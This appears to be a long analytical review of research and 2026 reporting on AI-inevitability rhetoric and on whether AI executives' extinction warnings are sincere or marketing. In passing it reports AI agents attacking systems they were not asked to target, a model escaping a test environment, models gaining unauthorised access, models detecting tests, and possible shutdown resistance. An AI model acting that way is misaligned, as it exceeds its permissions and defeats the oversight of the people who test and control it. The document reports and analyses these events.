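In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) published all his codes and turned them into numbers to try to answer critics who call the method biased and unsystematic. The "techno-supremacy doctrine" is his name for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He started with an "AI executive elite" of 19 people: the heads and technical chiefs of large AI firms and Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg. He narrowed 32 essays, articles and book chapters published since 2017 to 14, two each by the seven people who had written most on the subject. Four of them run AI businesses (Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI), and the other three are investors (Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja). He did not include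 tweets or interviews, which excluded Musk and Hassabis.

Pérez-Urbina used twelve codes for the doctrine, an opposite for each, and ten more for ways of responding to a concern. He counted codes per thousand words, weighted them, and subtracted points for sentences that contradict the doctrine, admit a risk or propose a remedy other than technology. Suppose a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress and four that put efficiency first, or three and two per thousand words. The first code has a weight of two and the second a weight of one, so the text scores eight before any deductions.

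The weights strongly affect the score. Proposing a technical way to deal with a risk adds two points per mention, and refuting a concern adds one, even if the refutation is wrong. Since alignment is partly a technical problem, a sensible recommendation to test models better moves an executive's score towards techno-supremacy.

On average, the texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but scores varied widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's remarks to the 2023 AI Safety Summit scored as heavily opposed. Five of the seven writers scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. But two texts per person are weak evidence of a trend, and Pérez-Urbina concedes that a writer may just have been addressing a different audience. Amodei, for example, scored low in his speech to the summit and higher in an essay about the benefits of AI.

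The study's weakest point is that one man named the doctrine (TSD), wrote the codes and set the weights. He openly calls the paper an "anti-TSD piece of discourse". Because he published the scheme, someone who disagrees with him could at least reapply it and see if they get the same scores.

### Do companies present AI as inevitable?

Pérez-Urbina found both a promise of a near-utopian future and the idea that technology drives progress in ten of the 14 texts. His code covers any sentence that makes technology the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so the count doesn't show how many texts claim inevitability. A historian can think that electricity was essential to the twentieth century without thinking that nobody could have stopped it. Altman's 2017 post *The Merge*, where he claims inevitability outright, is not among the 14 texts.

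Closer reading gives better evidence. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both pick out the passage in which Altman sums up history by saying that people, after thousands of years of discovery, "figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into computer chips and then AI. The "we" in Altman's sentence is all of humanity. The sentence leaves out the firms that chose to build these systems and the investors who paid for them, so it seems fair to say that it makes AI look like the end point of a natural process.

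Other parts of Barkett's case are weaker. Altman wrote that the path to the new age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that exists before anyone decides to go there. But the path Altman describes depends partly on human will, which people can withhold. Barkett also treats Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" as a passive construction that hides who made it work. The verb is active, and the phrase describes something that had already happened, so a reader can infer little from it about what must happen next.

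Amodei's essay is harder still to classify, and two analysts using versions of the same method disagree about how it treats inevitability. Barkett concludes that both essays present human-level AI as historically inevitable. Barkett quotes Amodei's line that humanity was already headed somewhere, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", but the line refers to democracy and the rule of law, and Amodei declines to call even that outcome inevitable. Pérez-Urbina classifies the essay as "benign techno-optimism", a category he defines partly by its challenges to the idea that technology drives progress inevitably.

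Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI) can seem both certain and vague. AGI means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined date. Ordinary hype collapses when the product disappoints, but this promise is nearly impossible to check, so investment can continue. He sorts statements by AGI's promoters into nine areas of uncertainty. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. In his account, talk of salvation and talk of catastrophe both make AGI look unavoidable and resistance look futile.

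He is right that vagueness protects a forecaster, but his own examples are not as vague as his theory requires. Legg estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Amodei wrote in 2024 that it could come as early as 2026, and Hassabis said in 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030. Anyone can check what has happened by those dates. Altman's "few thousand days" to superintelligence, from September 2024, is less specific but still points to the early 2030s.

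The larger problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves describes his evidence only as "a series of statements and documents", without saying how many there are or how he chose them, so readers can't tell what he left out. He calls the paper theoretical, and the quotations illustrate the theory without testing it. He also places the open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, but the letter appeared in March. The error matters a little because he presents the two events as parts of one wave of publicity.

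### A witness, a senator and the missing option

The belief that AI is inevitable matters more when legislators hold it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses. She coded passages of one to six lines and grouped them into three themes: AI has tremendous potential benefits, AI is inevitable, and American firms must lead for the sake of American values. She argues that industry witnesses introduced these ideas and senators adopted them.

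At the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI could either give people, institutions and the senators themselves "time to come to grips with this technology" or build "a super powerful AI system in secret" and release it to the world all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy because OpenAI builds the system in both cases, and only when and how it releases the system differ. OpenAI could also decline to build it, or build it only after a regulator agreed, and Congress could forbid it. Leach acknowledges that Altman never calls AI inevitable in this passage, but says he takes its inevitability for granted.

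A milder reading is that Altman was comparing two ways of releasing a system, and a chief executive defending his release policy will not usually bring up the case for having no product. But his listeners had the power to add that third option, and nothing in his comparison would have prompted them to think of it.

At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said without prompting that some experts had written that developers should pause, but "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush in the Wild West, where there are no rules and everybody is trying to get to the gold "without very many law enforcers out there". Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to treat a pause as unfeasible, even though he believed that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

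Blumenthal's argument does not really support that conclusion, because a gold rush with too few law enforcers is normally a reason to appoint more of them. He was also predicting what legislators would do, though he was a legislator himself and led the subcommittee that was drafting ideas for AI law. Leach rightly notices that Blumenthal spoke of a pause as if he had no influence over it.

As an example of senators adopting the industry's language, Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia, who said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. If either borrowed the image from the other, it was Dally, though it is more likely that both used a stock phrase.

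Blumenthal dismissed a pause at the same hearing where he heard testimony from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed the open letter calling for one. His reasoning is also much older than OpenAI, so he could have picked it up from many other sources. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer who argued in 1993 that superintelligence would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build it first.

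One detail does suggest that senators adopted the industry's language. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and cancer, but added that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. Leach sees the same loss of caution in other senators. This is consistent with senators adopting the industry's hopes without its caveats, but nearly everyone gives cancer and climate change as examples.

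The transcripts show agreement, which makes influence plausible but does not prove it. To show influence, Leach would have needed to know what the senators thought before the witnesses testified, or to find wording that moved from testimony into a bill. The study's weakest point is that it gives representative quotations but doesn't count how many witnesses or senators voiced each theme. Even the most important count, how many participants came from industry, is unclear, because Leach says ten of sixteen did, although 21 people testified. Some of the boldest talk of benefits came from an academic, Russell, who put the cash value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

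### Safety as something only the builder can supply

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) asked what AI companies mean by "safety". They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven terms, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents, 25 from each company. About half were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces. Two of the researchers developed the codes together and tested them on samples, and one of them then coded the whole set. Some codes covered what the companies discuss, such as developer responsibility and the limits of enforcement, and others covered how they discuss it, for example through metaphors or talk of cautious innovation.

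Their main finding is that the companies' documents give developers, users, governments and civil society shared responsibility for AI safety, but rarely specify who pays or is held accountable when someone gets hurt. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

De and colleagues also found that the companies describe safety as a cycle of testing, release, monitoring and adjustment. OpenAI explained that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so some dangers become visible only once people use the product. This is true of many products. The approach also makes release a safety measure and the public part of the test, whether or not they agreed to take part. Because the cycle never ends, it is hard to say what would count as failure.

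OpenAI's charter makes the plainest claim that safety has to come from the builder. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. On that view, people who want AI to be safe need to build the most powerful AI, and critics who build nothing have little to offer. This is partly reasonable, because nobody can study how an advanced model misbehaves without access to one. But access would be enough for that purpose, and outsiders can have it without owning the company.

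The other studies contain versions of the same claim. At the Senate hearings, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", which would cover particular uses of AI but not the technology itself, so developers would keep control of what they build. Barkett argues that executives can make their firms seem indispensable just by describing a future that nobody could reach without those firms. Belsunces Gonçalves adds the case of Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers identity checks and a financial network for a world transformed by AI, so Altman's companies would supply both the disruption and a remedy for it.

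The documents also contain evidence against the thesis, and De and colleagues' handling of it is the study's weakest point. Google wrote that some uses of AI could be so transformative that leaving the decision to companies "would be undemocratic". The researchers interpret this as Google strengthening its authority over everything else. Similarly, they treat the companies' invitations to outside experts as a borrowed language of participation that reinforces corporate power. If disclaiming authority also counts as claiming it, no document could have counted against the thesis. They also start from a definition of safety that includes inclusion and equitable access, so a company page about biological weapons was bound to look narrow. They do admit that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise.

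Word counts are less prone to that problem. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. The 2024 articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" or related words seven times. Only 16 of the 424 articles mentioned ethics. The one that used the word most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included it.

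These are totals, so mentions of safety have grown partly because OpenAI publishes far more than it did in 2016. The gap between "safety" and "ethics" is still striking. It could mean that OpenAI prefers words that make engineers the experts, since philosophers and the people affected have as much to say about ethics as any programmer. But a word count cannot show this, and an engineer worried about biological weapons would also write "safety" far more often than "ethics".

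### The missing control set

None of the four main studies compared company texts with a control set, such as essays on AI by academics, which limits what anyone can conclude from the patterns they found. Pérez-Urbina found that 13 of the 14 texts he studied admitted a risk and then managed or justified it, usually in a way that favoured technology. The other text, by Andreessen, admitted no risk. Pérez-Urbina considers this pattern insidious, but most people who raise a problem in print go on to propose a remedy, and professors of computer science probably propose technical remedies at least as often as chief executives do.

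The same gap weakens Barkett's main argument. Barkett reasons that because Altman and Amodei compete and have good reason to sound different, any structure their essays share must come at least partly from the position their companies occupy. If so, people in other positions should write differently, but many of them make similar claims about inevitability. Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with publishing, in 1983, the first claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams had already extrapolated from the growth of coal output to a law of accelerating progress, and he later predicted that the curve would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites earlier research which found that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable in their policy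 documents. The companies may still make the claim more often or more forcefully than others, but these studies did not measure that.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison shows that writers can take AI's power to do damage seriously without treating AI as unstoppable. They examined one text each from Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms to marginalised communities. MIRI and DAIR both take this position. MIRI calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate development, and DAIR thinks that people can refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. However, the comparison covers only three texts, and none comes from a frontier AI company.

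Wilfley and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by comparing OpenAI's web articles with its research publications. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 31 of 180 publications (17%) and in 4% of the web articles. Audience evidently makes a difference, though part of the gap may arise because some research conferences ask for an ethics statement. Because OpenAI wrote both sets, the comparison cannot show how the company differs from the rest of the field. *Brainrot* (2026) compares the safety priorities of seven model developers with publication trends at AI research venues from 2022 to 2025, but it covers which risks companies and researchers discuss, not whether they think AI can be stopped.

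Researchers can now analyse very large numbers of texts without much difficulty. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to map topics across millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up, which suggests that not everyone thinks the pace is fixed. A fair test of the companies' language would need far fewer texts. Researchers could give coders essays of similar length by executives, academics and campaigners, with the names removed so that the coders don't know who wrote each one.

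## Whether the warnings are sincere or a sales pitch

Executives' choice of words is weaker evidence of their sincerity than what they said before they had a company to promote, what they tell investors who can sue them, and how much money they have given up. Critics suspect several motives, and a fact that refutes one suspicion may have no bearing on another.

### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

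Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies it to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September set off weeks of argument about extinction, and to Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there. Hubinger supported Coxon and put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Seymour argues that a technology powerful enough to kill everyone also looks worth an enormous investment.

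Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people giving them intend it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. The technology journalist Brian Merchant says in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) that the story leaves Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to make the most money. He also cites John McCarthy's 1973 statement that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get funding for a summer study.

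The science writer Philip Ball writes in Prospect that AI already fills the internet with junk, takes authors' work without permission, uses a lot of energy and threatens jobs, and that none of this requires a machine that can overpower humanity. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who argues that people who build regulations around a fantasy give up on governing the technology they have. Seymour also thinks unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation, according to a summary of his essay in Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that armies already use AI systems to kill people.

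Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. On this theory, frightened legislators pass rules that start-ups, unlike rich companies, can't afford to follow.

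### Fears older than the companies

The blogger Scott Alexander shows in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that Amodei's warnings began before he had anything to market, which suggests they did not begin as marketing. In October 2013, Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others debated how to deal with the risk of superintelligence, in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

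In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of AI laboratories might eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. The coalition proposal closely resembles the one Amodei made publicly nine years later, so he did not invent it to sell shares.

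This is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere, but commerce may still influence when he speaks and how forcefully. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he was speaking more forcefully because powerful AI was closer. His company was also growing very fast, and a cynic would have predicted the same change.

Altman's record is harder to interpret. Garrison Lovely, who collected executives' remarks on extinction, observed in 2024 that Altman had played the danger down as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. By September 2026 Altman was calling even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", and he said that OpenAI would not go public that year because of safety concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Someone who used extinction mainly to attract capital would instead have warned only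 when he wanted money. Still, Altman's message has changed so much that he may be adapting it to each audience.

Lovely also found that most heads of the largest technology companies dismissed the risk or played it down. Musk was the only one who explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence. If fear sold AI, Nvidia should have been spreading it, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared AI to a microwave oven. This is good evidence against a conspiracy of Big Tech as a whole, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because Amazon and Apple have other products to protect and would gain little from rules written for two AI companies.

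People with no AI company to promote are worried too. Alexander points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and to surveys of academic researchers. He overstates their distance from the industry, since Hinton worked at Google until 2023, but Hinton left to speak freely.

### A pitch that frightens the customers

In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), the economist Noah Smith says he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are sincere in their fears about AI. He imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly, paralyses the whole family and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. He says this only modestly exaggerates what the two companies tell the world. He finds the talk of extinction less foolish than the talk of mass unemployment, because a company that asks for regulation is at least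 proposing to reduce the danger.

Smith's argument works better for the public than for investors, who may be happy to own part of something frightening. The evidence from the stock market is mixed. Hindustan Times reported that in the two trading days after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion because investors feared that AI companies would buy fewer chips. Prices rose again once he and Altman made clear that they did not plan to cut investment, though enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped.

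On 30 November Amodei announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model, and the company's shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The software blog Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the rise was a reward for Amodei's warning.

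The same blog lists Anthropic's warnings beside its product launches and fundraising and finds that this year they always coincide. That is to be expected, because almost any date in the second half of 2026 is close to a launch or fundraising event. Anthropic filed for a share sale in June and October, released new models in September and November, and went public on 19 November.

### Do the warnings crowd out present harms?

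Anthropic is probably not warning about extinction to distract the public from present harms. It keeps drawing attention to job losses by predicting that AI will eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar work. It also took an expensive stand on military AI, one of the subjects that Shoker says talk of extinction pushes aside. The company refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

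A narrower version of Ball's complaint still holds. The list of risks that opens Amodei's September essay covers loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. It leaves out the copying of authors' work and data centres' energy use, which AI companies would have to spend money to put right. Sincere people can also distract others without meaning to. Researchers have run experiments to test whether warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms.

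In the argument about regulation, Stilgoe assumes that preparing for one danger means neglecting another. Legislators who spend time on one danger do have less for others, but the same rule can sometimes address more than one. If a rule gave outside evaluators access to a company's systems, they could look for both unauthorised hacking and early signs that a model is escaping control, though not for excessive water use.

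### Who would pay for the rules?

Sacks challenged Amodei and Altman in September to prove their good faith. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them that their companies are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like, and that insisting on their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. The challenge is fair, but he also told them to stop seeking an antitrust exemption to form a cartel, and then recommended that they agree with each other not to build superintelligence, which competitors may need the exemption to do.

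The argument that the warnings are a bid for regulatory capture depends on who bears the costs. An audit costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, whereas damages grow with the harm a product does. Townhall therefore found it suspicious that Amodei's September essay asked for audits and did not mention product liability. In November he wrote, in passages quoted in TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

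Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports Sacks's reply that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, but that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But it would be harder on a new company trying to catch up, which would have to pay for the same tests, evaluators and waiting periods with far less money than the large laboratories have.

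The best evidence for Sacks's suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress, as Politico reported in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state laws.

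Anthropic evidently asked legislators for less regulation than its chief executive's essays would lead readers to expect. But a weak federal law would have put few restrictions on its rivals too, so the draft looks more like an ordinary attempt to avoid strict regulation than a plan to burden competitors with it.

The industry's earlier behaviour doesn't fit the capture theory well either. Lovely pointed out that Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support a milder successor, SB 53, in 2025. A company hoping to capture the federal government would also have reason to stay friendly with it, but Amodei likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, and a year later his quarrel with the administration was putting billions of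 dollars in contracts at risk, according to Mint's *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*.

Sacks also says that METR, a nonprofit whose evaluators Amodei wants to let into AI companies, is too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall adds that two wealthy investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund organisations that campaign on AI safety. Such ties are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose its evaluators, but they are poor evidence of a plot, because rich people who feared AI would plausibly fund both campaigners and the company they considered most careful.

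### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must publish a prospectus with a section on risk factors. Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026, and Hindustan Times reported its contents. Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October. The published version has 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and Mills gives a word count in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

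| Prospectus | Pages on risk | Total pages | Words on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September draft | about 80 | 261 (main body only) | not reported |
| Anthropic, October filing | 93 | 335 | 69,800 |
| SpaceX | about 38 | 277 | not reported |
| Quantinuum | not reported | not reported | 50,400 |
| Meta | not reported | not reported | 15,600 |

Anthropic's September draft devoted about 31% of its main body to risk, compared with about 14% for SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic described its business in only 48 pages. It warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also warned that models might resist being shut down and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

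The State of AI, a news site, argues that these words deserve more weight than the same words in an interview, because a company can be held liable for its prospectus. Investors who lose money can sue if the prospectus contained an important falsehood or left out an important risk, so lawyers check every factual claim. They also have a reason to add every hazard anyone can think of, because listing a risk costs the company almost nothing and omitting one that materialises can be very expensive.

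Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long and varied list of risks. Quantinuum's risk section was more than three times as long as Meta's, although few people expect its quantum computers to cause human extinction. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of what its managers believe.

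The warning about humanity is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, because Anthropic wrote that AI *could* pose existential risks, which no shareholder could prove false. But the law did not force the company to include the warning. Musk has spoken publicly about AI annihilating humanity, and SpaceX went public in June, yet Mills describes Anthropic's filing as the first in modern history to go to such existential extremes.

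Statements about what has already happened are more informative, because a false one would endanger the company. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It also admitted that it cannot fully assess a model's safety if the model may have detected that it is being tested. Neither admission makes the product sound more attractive, except to people who find any sign of power attractive.

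Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, which is in tension with the calls for a slowdown. It called safety work "resource-intensive" but did not say how much it costs. It said separately that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research had gone to safety in a sample week in July.

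Anthropic's prospectus listed a recent decision to postpone training a new model by more than a month among the risks to its competitive position. In November, Amodei presented a delay of at least six weeks as an example of responsible conduct. Tech Trenches takes these to be the same delay and finds the change of tone cynical. But caution can be both responsible and bad for business, and Anthropic would have had more to explain if it had told investors that the delay carried no competitive risk.

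### What slowing down would cost Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

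Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators that access. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

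By Amodei's own account, the September plan would demand little of Anthropic. Evaluators might see trade secrets, but TheZvi reports that companies have since given them less access than Amodei promised. The more demanding steps depended on competitors and governments. Anthropic released another model ten days after the essay.

Other executives quickly endorsed the idea, which also required little of them. Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address Amodei's main fear, which is about models that companies use internally to build better models. Hassabis also supported the call. Transformer's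 *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that he had said in January he would favour a pause if every company and country joined.

TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that no company had named a forthcoming model it would delay. Vice President Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". Later that month OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models, after one of its systems escaped a test environment. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but Congress passed no law.

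The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* made an international version of the capture charge, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The charge has some merit because Amodei wants a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. He is open about that aim, however.

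Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can help to build better AI, and government power to block models that become more capable without becoming safer. Under the limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. If it produced such a model every six months, its researchers would have to use an older one for a third to half of the time.

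The rule would hurt Anthropic by taking away some of the speed it gains from its own use of AI. METR estimated that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to that use. But the rule would also apply to Anthropic's closest competitors, so the company might slow down without falling behind them.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable, and it postponed its next big training run from November to January. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would halve a three-month lead. He added in a footnote that smaller-scale work would recover some of the time but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели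 минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report. Outsiders cannot check the original schedule, and the products on sale in November came out on time.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In the best-documented case, in 2022, the company had finished training Claude, but he decided not to release it because he feared starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Nobody then knew how large the market would be, but a company that warned of danger purely as advertising would have released the chatbot.

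On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They said OpenAI would rather never build it than lose control of it, but they gave no threshold, date or means of enforcement. Hassabis backed a British call for a global agreement that people must always control AI, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was no way forward without regulation. None of these three statements has so far required the people who made it to give anything up.

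### Sincere people can be wrong

Even Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he thinks they are confused. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who talk about its "goals" are describing regular behaviour and then mistaking the description for a cause. He says the agents in the Hugging Face attack did what OpenAI's engineers had set them up to do.

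The engineers did loosen the restrictions, but this argument is less reassuring than Seymour suggests. A system that behaves as if it were pursuing a goal can do the same damage whether or not it wants anything. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and a lack of intent would not have made the owners of those targets any safer.

The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a more practical objection in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligence. He says that nobody knows how to make such a machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will program better versions of themselves as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s.

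METR's researchers, who worked inside Anthropic from August to October, estimated that progress had doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which would be an early form of the process Newport dismisses. In November, according to Ya Libnan, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. Developers did not know how to write a program that could find such an attack, but they were able to train one. Not knowing how to design a superintelligent machine may not prevent them from producing it either.

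Newport is right that nobody has built superintelligence, and METR found that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, not from AI working alone. But to show that the companies cannot succeed, he would need a reason to expect progress to stop. He says many key innovations are missing but does not name them. Evidence from late 2026 makes his confidence look misplaced, though it does not prove that superintelligence is near.

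He is more persuasive about the harm that trying causes. He writes that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do on the way. He thinks this is why OpenAI ran such a reckless experiment, which would mean that the company's sincerity made it more dangerous.

### Building what they fear

Sacks told CBS News in September that it made no sense for Amodei to run a frontier AI company if he thought frontier AI would end humanity. Sacks said Amodei should explain how to make it safe or step aside, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Amodei has not said that AI *will* end humanity, but it is reasonable to demand this of anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe as high as 25%. The demand also makes sense only if Amodei believes his own warnings, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's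 claim that the fear is a commercial tactic.

People who warn about AI but keep building it usually argue that someone worse would build it otherwise. Smith thinks worried people keep going mainly because they expect Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party to get there first if they stop. Seymour writes, more sourly, that "the risk is the justification". The argument can be valid only for the most careful company, but every company can believe it is that one. Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field as well as setting an example for it.

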